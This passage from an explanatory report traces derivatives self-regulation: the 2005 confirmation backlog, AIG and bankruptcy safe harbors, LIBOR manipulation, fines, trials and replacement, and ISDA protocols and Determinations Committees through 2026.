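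An official at the British regulator called the backlog "an accident waiting to happen". The regulators worried about what would happen if a large borrower defaulted while dealers did not know who owed them money.

Dealers had the legal right to reject transfers they had not approved, but they kept accepting them. A dealer that insisted on consent would have annoyed its hedge-fund clients and lost business to dealers that didn't insist on it. This was the prisoner's dilemma again, within a contract meant mainly for coordination. ISDA had tried to fix the problem with a standard transfer form in 2002, new provisions in 2003 and best-practice guidance in 2004, but none of these changed what a dealer would lose by being the first to insist on consent.

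### The New York Fed brings the dealers together

Regulators had known about the backlogs at individual banks since late 2003 and had pressed each bank separately. By spring 2005 they had concluded that this was not working. No single regulator oversaw all the dealers or knew the total backlog. In September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in all 14 dealers, together with their American, British, German and Swiss supervisors. *Major dealers issue joint letter to Fed on credit derivatives*, another Risk.net report, reports that some dealers had by then threatened to suspend trading with hedge funds, and describes the meeting as apparently coercing the industry into acting together.

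The dealers replied in October with a joint plan. They promised to cut the number of confirmations more than 30 days late, move trades onto an electronic system and send the regulators monthly figures. They also backed a new ISDA protocol, a standard amendment that required firms that signed it to get consent electronically before transferring a trade. Some customers hesitated to sign because they feared dealers would be slow to answer requests for consent, so the major dealers agreed to reply within two hours. About 2,000 firms had signed by the end of November.

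| | Target cut | Confirmations over 30 days late | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | – | 97,650 | – |
| January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| October 2006 | – | 5,558 | 94% |

The New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Progress in Credit Derivatives Markets* (2006) confirmed that each of the 14 dealers, and not just the group as a whole, had met the January target. Some of the work was basic, with staff from two dealers sitting in a room and comparing their trades until almost all of them matched. The share of trades that dealers confirmed electronically rose from 46% to 85% in 13 months, and the number of late transfers fell from about 39,500 to about 940, although trading kept growing.

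Part of this improvement might have come anyway, since the electronic system had existed since late 2003 and was already spreading. But the dealers and other firms that GAO interviewed all considered the regulators' push instrumental, and said it had helped persuade reluctant customers to sign the protocol. After October 2006 the number of late confirmations rose again, to 11,940 in March 2007, though by then 18 dealers were reporting and monthly trading had risen by more than 80%.

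The contract already required consent for transfers, so the regulators did not need to write a new rule. They removed the penalty for enforcing the existing one by making all the large dealers act at the same time. After that, the dealers largely policed each other. Most transfers went from a hedge fund to another dealer, so a dealer that accepted one without consent would be found out by the rival on the other side of the trade.

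### What the contract left out

The standard terms of the Master Agreement govern what two firms owe each other but do not limit how much either firm owes to everyone else. A cautious dealer could negotiate extra protection for itself, but no one was responsible for the total across the market. When the car-parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, for instance, it had $5.2 billion of bonds and loans outstanding, but credit derivatives on its debt came to an estimated $28 billion, according to GAO.

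The failure of the insurer AIG in September 2008 showed how dangerous this could be. Its financial arm had sold about $400 billion of protection through credit default swaps, while the whole group had only about $100 billion of equity (Roe, 2011, *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator*). Because AIG had the highest credit rating, its trading partners did not at first ask for collateral. Instead, AIG promised to hand over large amounts if its rating fell or the securities it insured lost value. Both happened, its partners demanded the collateral, and the American government provided $85 billion to rescue the company.

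AIG's trading partners were exercising their contractual rights. The losses could reach taxpayers without anyone breaking a rule, so better enforcement of the contracts would not have prevented them. The code did not cover the risk to the public. Dealers had good reason to write rules that protected them from their trading partners, but much less reason to protect the public from the risks that they and their partners created together.

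Public regulation did not fill the gap. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, said it planned to examine the swap market more closely. Congress responded in 2000 with a law that exempted most swaps between sophisticated parties from the main statute on commodity trading. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy, whom Biggins quotes, wrote that a visitor to the offices of the committee handling the bill would have found ISDA's lobbyist "writing important pieces of the legislation".

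### Did the bankruptcy privileges make firms careless?

Policymakers had expected trading partners to help regulate one another. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2003 that derivatives dealers had strong incentives to monitor one another and that this private regulation usually limited risk better than the government could. Roe argues that bankruptcy law had weakened those incentives for years.

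By 2008, when a company went bankrupt, a firm that held derivatives with it could immediately end the contracts and sell its collateral, which other creditors could not do. The firm could also keep payments and collateral it had received just before the bankruptcy, which an ordinary creditor must often return if it received them in the last 90 days. Lenders in the repo market had the same privileges. In a repo, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, so the deal works as a short-term loan with the security as collateral.

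These privileges give a dealer less reason to be cautious. In the earlier example, suppose the dealer's trading partner has a 5% chance of failing. Without netting, the dealer's expected loss is 5% of 70, or 3.5. With netting, it is 0.7. If the dealer also holds collateral worth 20 that it can sell at once, its expected loss is zero, and it has little reason to study the partner's accounts or take its business to a safer firm. The risk shifts to other creditors, who have more reason to watch the partner but are often less able to. Roe argues that for the largest firms, the most important of these creditors was the United States government, which would pay for a rescue.

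Roe finds this pattern in two of the failures of 2008. Goldman Sachs kept buying protection from AIG even as its exposure to AIG grew, which would make sense if it expected to keep whatever collateral it could collect. Bear Stearns had borrowed about $100 billion in the repo market, mostly overnight. This debt equalled a quarter of its assets and eight times its equity, or six times its equity after subtracting similar loans it had made to others. Roe doubts that lenders would have lent it so much on such terms without the privileges.

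This is an argument from incentives, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Congress extended the privileges as the market grew, but Roe admits that it is hard to tell whether the privileges made the market grow or the market's growth led Congress to extend them. Goldman may have misjudged AIG, as the rating agencies did, and one press report found that Goldman's collateral would not have fully protected it. Roe also accepts that other causes of the 2008 bailouts were probably more important.

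Edwards and Morrison had raised a different worry four years before the crisis. In 1998 the Federal Reserve arranged a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a huge hedge fund, because it feared the effect on markets if the fund's trading partners all sold their collateral at once. The trading partners could do that only because derivatives were exempt from the stay. Edwards and Morrison argued that this exemption, which was meant to stop one failure from spreading, had created the danger of a run.

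They would still keep the exemption, for another reason. The stay exists to hold a business together when its assets are worth more inside it than outside. A factory loses value if a creditor carries off its machines, but a firm can replace a swap in the market, so letting a creditor take the swap does not destroy a business that might have survived. Roe wants Congress to cut the privileges back sharply and keep only the useful ones.

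The industry defends the privileges as a protection against contagion. If a large dealer failed and the law froze its contracts, its partners would not know whether their trades still stood, and prices could move against them while they waited. Their losses might then cause them to fail too. Regulators shared this fear, and Congress accepted it in 1982, when a House report warned of a "chain reaction of insolvencies". The risk is real for a dealer that relies on one trade to offset another. But the law goes further than this risk justifies, as Edwards and Morrison point out, because the exemption also applies when the bankrupt firm is too small to endanger anyone else.

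The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, questions whether derivatives deserve so much of the blame for 2008. It argues that simpler kinds of borrowing did most to magnify the losses at Bear Stearns and Lehman. This is a fair defence of swaps but a weaker defence of the privileges, because they also covered the repo loans that Bear relied on.

In *The Bankruptcy-Law Safe Harbor for Derivatives*, Schwarcz and Sharon trace the privileges to a series of small steps that the industry lobbied for. In their account, each step seemed to justify the next, without a rigorous review of the consequences. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, did not cut back the privileges.

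## LIBOR under the banks' own rules, and its replacement, 1986 to 2024

The two sides of a swap with a floating interest rate need a figure for the rate that both will accept. From 1986 the usual choice was LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which a trade association calculated each day from the borrowing costs that large banks reported. Courts would enforce payment at whatever rate LIBOR gave, but nobody regularly checked the banks' reports. Some banks misreported for years before regulators fined them, took over supervision of the benchmark and eventually closed it.

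### How the banks set the rate

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), which had about 240 member banks, ran LIBOR through a subsidiary. Awrey describes the daily routine. At about 11 a.m., each bank on a panel of between eight and eighteen gave the rate at which it could borrow from other banks, without collateral, if it asked for offers of a reasonable size just before 11. The data company Thomson Reuters collected the answers, discarded the highest and lowest quarter and averaged the rest. By 11:45 it had published the average and each bank's submission. It did this for ten currencies and fifteen borrowing periods, from overnight to a year, which made 150 rates a day.

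The question was about the rate at which a bank could borrow, so a bank on the Swedish kronor panel had to name a rate even if it had borrowed nothing in that currency for eleven months. In 2012 the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a managing director at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the country's financial regulator, to examine the system. *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (HM Treasury, 2012) found no standard procedure for checking submissions against other evidence. The BBA left oversight to a committee made up mostly of major banks, and did not publish the committee's membership or any action the committee took against a bank.

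Wheatley estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion used LIBOR. Interest-rate swaps accounted for $165 trillion to $230 trillion of this, and most of the rest was futures, options and similar contracts. Company loans came to about $10 trillion, and some household mortgages also followed the rate. These are mostly notional amounts. More than half of the swaps and floating-rate bonds in Wheatley's figures used just one of the 150 rates, the three-month dollar rate.

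### Sixteen banks and one basis point

If a panel of sixteen banks submits honest rates from 4.01% to 4.16%, in steps of 0.01 percentage points, Thomson Reuters drops the four lowest and the four highest. It averages the remaining eight, which run from 4.05% to 4.12%, to get a LIBOR of 4.085%.

Traders measure changes in interest rates in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point. If a bank must pay LIBOR for three months on swaps with a notional amount of $10 billion, one basis point is worth $10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼, or $250,000. The table shows what the bank gains if it or others on its behalf submit lower figures.

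| Change in submissions | New LIBOR | Fall in basis points | Gain on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank goes from 4.10% to 4.07% | 4.08125% | 0.375 | $93,750 |
| One bank goes from 4.10% to 4.00% | 4.0775% | 0.75 | $187,500 |
| The highest bank goes from 4.16% to 4.00% | 4.075% | 1 | $250,000 |
| The four highest banks all go to 4.00% | 4.045% | 4 | $1,000,000 |

Trimming the highest and lowest submissions limits how far one bank can move the rate but does not prevent manipulation. If a bank submits 4.00% instead of its honest 4.10%, Thomson Reuters discards the false figure as one of the four lowest. An honest 4.04% that would have been discarded then counts towards the average in place of the 4.10%, so the rate falls. A bank whose honest figure is already among the four lowest cannot reduce the rate by submitting a lower one. Trimming gives even less protection when several banks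 act together.

Real positions could be larger. Awrey quotes a message from a Barclays trader who expected to lose $618,750 if the next day's rate came in at 4.0325%. He also cites the economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle, who considered a bank with a net exposure of $540 billion. Such a bank would make about $337 million if it could shift LIBOR by 25 basis points for a quarter.

### Traders seeking profit

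Traders who held LIBOR contracts wanted the rate higher or lower, depending on their positions, and asked the colleagues who made their bank's submissions to help. Investigators found hundreds of attempts at Barclays between January 2005 and June 2009 to move LIBOR or its euro equivalent, EURIBOR. At least one trader there shouted across the trading floor to check that no colleague held a position that would lose from the change. Others put reminders in their diaries to speak to the submitters.

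Traders also worked with rival banks. The case against the Swiss bank UBS covered thousands of attempts to influence rates, involving dozens of employees and at least six other firms. At Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), a trader paid brokers, who arrange deals between banks, to influence what other banks submitted for yen LIBOR. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* in that case describes wash trades, which are trades that cancel each other out, made only to earn the brokers a commission. These corrupt payments totalled at least £199,000 between September 2008 and August 2009. One manager also took part in the attempts to influence submissions.

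The people who lost money were on the other side of LIBOR contracts, often at firms that had never dealt with the bank responsible. A company that paid a fraction of a basis point too much could not notice it. Both the chance of detection and the likely loss of business in the compliance condition were therefore low.

### Banks hiding weakness

In the second half of 2007, as losses on American mortgages spread, banks became reluctant to lend to each other without collateral. Each bank's submission was public every day, and a high figure suggested that other banks thought the bank was risky. Senior managers at Barclays worried that the press would interpret its submissions this way, and less senior managers told the submitters to report lower rates. The FSA dated this practice, known as lowballing, from September 2007 to May 2009.

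A bank that submitted an honest figure could make itself look weak without correcting the rate. Suppose all sixteen banks would have to pay 4.30% to borrow, but fifteen of them submit 4.10%. If the sixteenth submits 4.30%, Thomson Reuters drops its figure as one of the four highest, and LIBOR stays at 4.10%. The honest bank now looks weaker than the other fifteen.

A Barclays manager described almost exactly this position in a phone call to the Financial Services Authority (FSA) on 17 April 2008. The manager said that Barclays had always been near the top of the range and so had been one of the four banks eliminated. It had put its "head above the parapet" the year before and "got it shot off". The manager summed up Barclays as "not clean clean, but clean in principle". *A review of the extent of awareness within the FSA* (2013), a report by the regulator's internal auditors, records the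 call.

Lowballing always pushed LIBOR down, so borrowers paid lenders too little interest. In September 2008, public data showed that something was wrong. Loans with collateral should carry a lower interest rate than loans without it, but banks bid 3.75% for 28-day loans against collateral from the Federal Reserve on a day when one-month dollar LIBOR, supposedly the rate for borrowing without collateral, was 3.19%.

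LIBOR would have drifted away from other rates even if every bank had given its best guess, so the gap of 0.56 percentage points does not measure how much banks lied. The auditors point out that few banks were lending for longer periods, prices moved quickly after 11 o'clock, and the cost of a loan could depend heavily on its size.

### What the authorities knew in 2008

At a Bank of England committee on 3 April, members noted that dollar LIBOR had at times appeared lower than the rates at which banks traded. *The Wall Street Journal* reported bankers' doubts on 16 April, and the BBA brought forward its annual review the same day. A BBA spokesman warned that it could ask a bank to leave a panel for misreporting, but did not think anyone was deliberately manipulating the figures. Over the next two days banks raised their submissions, and dollar LIBOR made its biggest jump since the previous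 August. The banks seem to have been correcting figures they knew were low, although one firm told the FSA that the announcement had also alarmed American investors and pushed up real borrowing costs.

In late May the *Journal* published its own analysis, which found that five banks, including Citigroup, UBS and JPMorgan, had submitted much lower rates than the price of insuring their debt with credit default swaps would imply. FSA staff found faults in the method, which seemed to compare three-month loans with six-month insurance. A March article from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had found no sign of manipulation.

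The New York Fed (2012) says its staff met the BBA and then drew up proposals, which included internal and external audits of what banks submitted. Timothy Geithner, its president, emailed the proposals to Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, on 1 June 2008. King replied that they "seem sensible", according to IBTimes UK's *Mervyn King Explicitly Warned in 2008 About Libor Rigging by US Officials*, and passed them to the BBA. Business Standard (2012) reported that Angela Knight, the BBA's chief executive, saw "no show stopper" in them.

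Each authority could regard the matter as another's responsibility. The Bank of England had no regulatory responsibility for LIBOR, as it stressed in a statement quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Geithner proposed Libor changes in 08* (2012). A Barclays employee had told the New York Fed what Barclays was doing, but King told Parliament in 2012 that the New York Fed had not passed this on to him, according to Central Banking's *NY Fed failed to share Libor low-balling fears with BoE, says King*.

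The FSA had the best information about the banks but made little use of it. Its auditors found 74 sets of messages from 2007 to 2009 that could have pointed to lowballing, 26 of them directly. The phone call about the parapet never went beyond the team that supervised Barclays. Staff were focused on keeping banks solvent, and since setting LIBOR was not a regulated activity, they treated its accuracy as the BBA's responsibility. In *FSA Internal Audit review of LIBOR Management Response* (2013), the FSA accepted that this focus had been too narrow.

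### What the BBA's review changed

The banks had told the BBA not to unsettle the markets with substantial changes to LIBOR, according to the minutes of an April meeting that Financial Services Authority (FSA) staff attended. In May an FSA official wrote that a threat to drop a bank from a panel might be credible only if the BBA carried it out, but the BBA dropped no banks. The market saw the result as a "damp squib", according to a Bank of England note quoted by the FSA's auditors.

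In June the BBA published a consultation paper that dealt mainly with what it called misunderstandings of LIBOR. The BBA did not say whether it had found any lowballing. In August it reported that respondents considered the rate "fundamentally robust and accurate". In December it announced two new subcommittees, one for rate-setting and one for oversight, and a disciplinary procedure. FSA staff were fairly impressed by these plans, but Wheatley found four years later that the oversight group might lack the staff, expertise and powers to catch misconduct. There was still no routine check of the submissions.

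The American Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) eventually pressed the BBA for information and individual banks for records. The BBA answered the CFTC's September 2008 request in February 2009, after the FSA had chased the BBA several times. When one bank offered to present its rate-setting methods to the CFTC in March 2009, the FSA declined an invitation to attend.

### Why users stayed

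Users had long suspected that LIBOR was open to manipulation. Awrey cites an allegation that banks had been manipulating it since at least 1991, and a report that someone had warned American regulators of the danger in 1996. Other benchmarks existed, including one based on repo loans, but none displaced LIBOR. Wheatley saw no noticeable fall in its use even after the Barclays case made the problem widely known. A clear majority of the users who answered his consultation wanted to keep it in some form.

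The network effect kept users on LIBOR. A company whose loan was tied to LIBOR needed a swap tied to it too, or it was exposed to any gap between the loan's rate and the swap's. Its bank then needed a matching LIBOR trade. American mortgage lenders had switched from local measures of borrowing costs to LIBOR because it was easier to hedge.

Leaving LIBOR also meant renegotiating old contracts. Two firms can amend a swap between themselves, but a syndicated loan has many lenders, and banks had packaged mortgages into bonds with thousands of holders. Wheatley feared that a quick replacement would destabilise markets and cause widespread lawsuits, so he recommended repairing LIBOR instead.

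### The fines

The first penalties came on 27 June 2012, when Barclays settled with the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the CFTC and the US Department of Justice. The *FSA Annual Report 2012/13* (2013) describes the regulator's fines on Barclays, UBS and RBS as the largest it had ever imposed. Other authorities followed, and the table lists some of the main fines.

| Authority | Fined | Amount |
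|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Authority (UK) | Barclays | £59.5 million |
| | UBS | £160 million |
| | RBS | £87.5 million |
| CFTC (US) | Barclays | $200 million |
| Department of Justice (US) | Barclays | $160 million |
| | Rabobank | $325 million |
| | Lloyds | $86 million |
| Dutch public prosecutor | Rabobank | €70 million |
| European Commission | Members of interest-rate derivatives cartels | More than €1.71 billion |

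UBS agreed to pay $1.5 billion across all authorities, and RBS more than $600 million. Awrey counted about $6.3 billion in fines on ten firms for LIBOR, EURIBOR and similar benchmarks, none of it imposed by the BBA, whose rules the firms had broken. His count stops in August 2014, when several investigations were still open, so it understates the final total.

Barclays' British and American fines totalled roughly $450 million, about 1,800 times the value of one basis point in the earlier example. A trader who expected such a penalty would have had good reason to stop, but the fines came seven years after the earliest attempts at manipulation in the case. The FSA had no rules written for LIBOR, so it had to rely on its general principles for regulated firms, such as the duty to observe proper standards of market conduct. Its powers over individual submitters were also limited.

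### The trials

Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted individual traders. In August 2015 a jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, of conspiracy to defraud by rigging LIBOR. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11. Hayes served five and a half years and left prison in January 2021, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, received four years in 2019 for rigging EURIBOR.

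In January 2022 an American appeals court reversed the convictions of two other traders in a LIBOR case. The Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent the cases of Hayes and Palombo back to the Court of Appeal. That court dismissed the appeals, but on 23 July 2025 five judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025).

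The ruling depended on the meaning of the question banks answered when they submitted LIBOR rates. Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades, but said he sought only figures within the range at which the bank could really borrow. The trial judge told the jury that a submission could not be honest if the bank had given any thought to its commercial advantage. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because a bank had to choose from a range of plausible rates. Its submission was therefore an opinion, and was false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion. The jury should have decided, as a question of fact, whether Hayes had agreed to false submissions, but the judge had in effect decided it for them.

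The court saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it did not find that the submissions were honest. It accepted that a jury might treat a trading motive as a sign that a figure was false. By the court's test, a bank that lowballed, reporting less than it believed it would have to pay, gave a false answer whatever its motive. The appeals did not concern the fines on the banks, which rested on different rules.

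LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025) reports that there will be no retrial. The Serious Fraud Office's investigation had produced nine convictions, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) reported in December that five more may be unsafe.

The ruling shows a weakness in the BBA's code that better enforcement would not have fixed. In the earlier example, a bank that lowers its figure from 4.10% to 4.07% gains $93,750 on a $10 billion book. If it could plausibly have borrowed at either rate, an investigator has to prove what the submitter believed. Prosecutors could attempt this only because traders had put so many of their requests in writing.

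### Regulators take over

Wheatley wanted the state to supervise LIBOR but not to run it. He argued that a private administrator would adapt the benchmark to its users' needs, provided the administrator was independent of the banks that supplied the figures. His ten-point plan of September 2012 therefore asked the BBA to give up LIBOR. It also called for public regulation of both the submitters and the administrator, records of the trades behind each submission, and outside audits. HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published* quotes the minister Greg Clark's conclusion that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed".

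Two of the proposals aimed to reduce the motives for misreporting. The first would keep each bank's submissions secret for three months, so that a high figure would no longer alarm the market that day. The delay would also make it harder for outsiders to spot a suspicious figure quickly, as the *Journal* had done. Under the second, the BBA would stop publishing rates for currencies and periods in which banks hardly traded. The number of rates eventually fell from 150 to 35.

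The government accepted the whole plan. From 2013, submitting rates for LIBOR was a regulated activity, and making false statements to manipulate it was a specific crime. A subsidiary of the exchange company ICE took over as administrator in 2014.

The repaired benchmark lasted only a few years. In 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor as conduct regulator, questioned whether LIBOR could survive. Banks had moved to other sources of funding, including secured loans, customer deposits and central banks, and too few still made the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure. They also had little reason to sit on a panel, because only panel banks ran the legal risk, while every user benefited from the rate. Wheatley had suggested that regulators might need the power to compel banks to take part. The panel banks agreed to continue until the end of 2021 to give users time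 to switch to other rates. The deadline was later extended to June 2023 for the main dollar rates.

Many swaps had already switched to a replacement rate under a standard ISDA amendment, but some old contracts could not be changed in time. For these, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used new legal powers to make ICE publish a "synthetic" LIBOR, calculated by formula instead of from banks' submissions. The FCA's *US dollar LIBOR panel has now ceased* (2023) explains that the dollar version was a replacement rate plus a fixed margin. ICE published the last three synthetic rates on 30 September 2024. The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) marked the end of a benchmark once used in contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion.

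### Rates that come from trades

LIBOR's main successors are SOFR for dollars, published by the New York Fed, and SONIA for sterling, published by the Bank of England. Both are calculated from overnight loans that have already been made. SOFR uses repo loans backed by US government bonds. SONIA uses large sterling deposits without collateral, and the Bank averages their rates after excluding the quarter of deposits by value with the lowest rates and the quarter with the highest.

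SOFR is a volume-weighted median. The New York Fed ranks the day's loans from the lowest rate to the highest, adds up the amounts in that order, and takes the rate at which the running total reaches half of all the money lent. Suppose lenders made loans of $20 billion at 4.00%, $40 billion at 4.02% and $40 billion at 4.05%. The running total reaches $50 billion, half of the $100 billion lent, among the loans at 4.02%, so SOFR for that day is 4.02%.

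A trader who wants a lower rate can no longer just ask a colleague for a lower number. If the trader's bank lends an extra $5 billion at 3.90%, the halfway point moves to $52.5 billion, where the rate is still 4.02%. To lower the rate to 4.00%, the bank would have to lend at least $60 billion at or below that rate, giving up interest to the rivals that borrowed from it. The attempt would cost even more in the real market, where daily lending is far larger than in this example.

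The new rates are not perfect substitutes for LIBOR. LIBOR rose when lenders became nervous about banks, so a bank that lent at LIBOR earned more when its own borrowing became expensive. SOFR and SONIA carry little of this credit risk because they are based on overnight loans, and the loans behind SOFR are also backed by collateral. Some newer benchmarks include the credit risk again, but the Bank of England and the FCA have warned against their widespread use, partly because the dollar versions could reintroduce many of LIBOR's dangers. A company that wants to know its interest bill three months ahead can use forward-looking versions of the new rates, though the authorities want firms to limit this.

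### Conflict, detection or a missing market

One explanation of LIBOR's failure is that the people who made and enforced its rules had a conflict of interest. The BBA lobbied for the banks it was supposed to oversee, and many respondents to Wheatley thought this ruled out credible supervision. Awrey also stresses this conflict, and sees a similar one in the dealer panels that interpret ISDA's credit derivatives. In 2008 the BBA received warnings from the press, the FSA and the New York Fed but punished nobody, which fits this explanation well. But the FSA, which did not lobby for the banks, also failed to investigate them until US authorities had begun.

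Weak detection explains the traders' misconduct better. Their requests moved LIBOR by amounts too small for an outsider to notice, and the evidence was inside the banks. The Financial Services Authority's auditors read about 97,000 documents from its files for 2007 to 2009 and found no reference to manipulation by traders. Lowballing was easier to detect, because a newspaper could find signs of it in public prices, but no body had both the power and the will to demand the banks' records.

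The third explanation is that there was too little lending left to measure. It cannot account for traders' requests in 2005 and 2006, before lending between banks dried up in the crisis. But it helps explain why lowballing was so hard to prove in 2008, and it is the best explanation of why LIBOR ended. By 2014 the benchmark had an independent administrator, a public supervisor and a criminal law against manipulation, which did much to fix the first two problems. Stronger enforcement could push banks to report their honest opinion, but there were still too few loans to check that opinion against.

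## Dealers amend and interpret their own contracts, 2009 to 2026

When regulators decided to close LIBOR, firms still held swaps that would run for years beyond it. Each contract belonged to the two firms that had signed it, so no trade association could rewrite it. ISDA therefore created a protocol that changes the contracts between all the firms that sign it. Dealers had also taken over the interpretation of credit default swaps. Since 2009, committees of dealers and investors have ruled on when these swaps pay out, although the members often stand to gain or lose money from the ruling.

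### How a protocol works

ISDA wrote its first protocol in 1998 to prepare contracts for the euro. For each protocol, ISDA publishes a standard text that firms cannot renegotiate. A firm that accepts the text sends ISDA an adherence letter, and ISDA adds the firm's name to a public list. The new terms then apply to every contract the protocol covers between that firm and any other firm on the list. When another firm signs, its covered contracts with earlier signatories change without those firms having to do anything. Contracts with firms that have not signed stay the same.

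If 1,000 firms all traded with one another, 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500, pairs of firms would have to negotiate amendments to their contracts. A protocol replaces those negotiations with one letter from each firm. Real firms trade with far fewer partners, but a dealer with 5,000 clients would still face 5,000 negotiations, and any client could ask for a concession in return for its signature. A protocol prevents this bargaining because its text is fixed. Signing also becomes more worthwhile as more firms sign, because a new signatory updates its contracts with every earlier signatory it trades with.

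Protocols therefore remove much of the cost of moving old contracts to a better standard, and that cost is one of the reasons bad standards survive. But Awrey points out that somebody has to write the protocol. Users who want to escape a rule that suits the dealers depend on ISDA, and on the dealers it represents, to write one that changes it.

### The Big Bang

A credit default swap pays out when the named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. Until 2009 the buyer usually handed the seller one of the borrower's bonds and received its full face value. This worked badly when there were more swaps than bonds, because buyers competed for bonds to deliver and drove up the price. The two sides could instead settle in cash. On a $10 million contract, if the bonds had fallen to 70 cents on the dollar, the seller would pay $3 million. But they had to agree on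 a price for bonds that hardly traded.

They also had to agree that a credit event had happened. If a dealer had bought protection from one firm and sold it to another, the first might deny a default that the second insisted on. By convention, the dealer on the trade usually decided first, and a customer who objected could take the matter to a third party, typically another dealer.

After Lehman failed in 2008, Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, wanted a quick overhaul. The NZ Herald reports that executives from the largest dealers and investment firms met at Goldman Sachs's headquarters at his request and worked out a new system on whiteboards. ISDA put it into effect on 8 April 2009 through what traders called the Big Bang Protocol. Five regional Determinations Committees would decide whether a credit event had occurred, and their rulings would bind everyone who used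 the standard terms. After a credit event, an auction would set one price for the borrower's debt.

Customers had little choice about joining. Awrey quotes the law firm Ropes & Gray's prediction that dealers would insist on the new terms in every future trade. But a single ruling also had a strong public justification. Regulators wanted clearing houses to stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee both sides of each trade, which is impossible if identical contracts can have different outcomes.

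### Who decides

The rules provide for ten dealers and five investment firms on each committee. Dealers qualify mainly by the volume of credit default swaps they trade. Any party to a contract can submit a question, but the committee normally considers it only if a minimum number of members agree. The most important rulings, including whether a credit event has occurred, need 80% of the votes. If no answer reaches that level, three outside experts hear arguments and choose between the answers. How easily they can overrule the committee depends on how its members voted.

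| Votes for the leading answer, out of 15 | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 80% or more | The answer is binding |
| 10 or 11 | 67% or 73% | It stands unless all three experts prefer another |
| 8 or 9 | 53% or 60% | Two of the three experts can replace it |

ISDA's *To the market's credit* (2012) cites the 80% threshold as a safeguard, in reply to critics who compared the committees to a cartel. The threshold stops the ten dealers from settling a question on their own, but if all ten vote together, they need to persuade only one of the three experts.

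### Greece, March 2012

The committees' most closely watched case was Greece's debt restructuring. European governments had hoped that bondholders would accept losses voluntarily. This would not have triggered the swaps, because a restructuring counted only if it bound all holders. In February 2012 Greece passed a law adding collective action clauses to its domestic bonds. These clauses let a large majority of bondholders impose new terms on the rest.

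On 1 March the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had yet occurred. Greece had given itself the power to force losses on unwilling bondholders but had not yet used it. To some investors it looked as if the banks were helping themselves, or the governments, to avoid a payout. On 9 March, after Greece used that power, the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred. Ten days later an auction valued the debt at 21.5% of face value, so sellers paid 78.5 cents for each dollar of protection, or about $2.5 billion in total.

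The contract's wording can explain both rulings, so they are poor evidence that members voted for their own profit. The case did expose a fault in the contract. By the time of the auction, Greece had exchanged most of the old bonds, and the payout matched investors' losses partly because the new bonds happened to trade at very low prices. In 2014 ISDA changed the terms for government debt so that an auction could value whatever bondholders had received in exchange. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026), which now oversees the system, asked a working group in July to consider the same change for European companies and possibly North American ones.

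### LIBOR's conflict in another form

Awrey argues that the committees share LIBOR's weakness because their members rule on contracts they hold themselves. In April 2014, nine of the world's 16 largest derivatives dealers sat on both a LIBOR panel and the committee for the Americas.

A member could vote for whichever answer made its own contracts profitable, trade votes with another member, or buy and sell before a ruling became public. The rules at the time let parties challenge an outside expert with a conflict of interest, but had no procedure for challenging a member. ISDA did not check whether members followed the rules, and members were liable only for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct. Awrey did not expect the investment firms to restrain the dealers either, since an investor may hold the same position as a dealer.

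A corrupt ruling would be harder to arrange than a false LIBOR submission, because it needs many votes and attracts far more attention. ISDA (2012) noted that it published each firm's vote. Members also had to rely on information that was public or that they could publish, so outsiders could check a ruling against the contract. Outsiders still could not see how much each member stood to gain or lose.

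The best test of the argument so far is Linklaters' *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), the law firm's review for ISDA. The committees had considered 142 questions in five years, answering about 20% within a week and 57% within a month. Most decisions were unanimous, and only four questions had ever gone to the outside experts. Linklaters found broad agreement that the committees usually reached the right answer.

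That is a better record than LIBOR's, but it is not conclusive. ISDA had asked Linklaters not to review the substance of any ruling, and nine of the organisations Linklaters consulted were committee members. Unanimity is also ambiguous because, as Awrey observed, it can mean that a question was easy or that members colluded. Several of those consulted suggested to Linklaters that members also hesitated to dissent because other firms had accused past dissenters of voting for their own interests. Publishing votes may therefore discourage honest disagreement as well as biased voting.

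In January 2016 the committees tightened their rules to require each member to have a written policy on conflicts of interest and inside information. ISDA (2016) told firms to keep these policies for at least five years. The people deciding a firm's vote also had to be sufficiently independent of its traders, and in practice they are now lawyers.

Linklaters found serious gaps in these rules. A firm's lawyer could know how much the firm stood to gain from a ruling, and the firm's traders could lobby that lawyer about the vote. Some firms had stricter policies, but other traders could not see them, and the committees' secretary did not check that members followed even the minimum rules. One regulator remarked that the LIBOR banks also had conflict policies. Most of the regulators Linklaters interviewed said conflicts of interest were their main concern, and they warned that their inaction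 to date did not mean they approved.

### Defaults made to order

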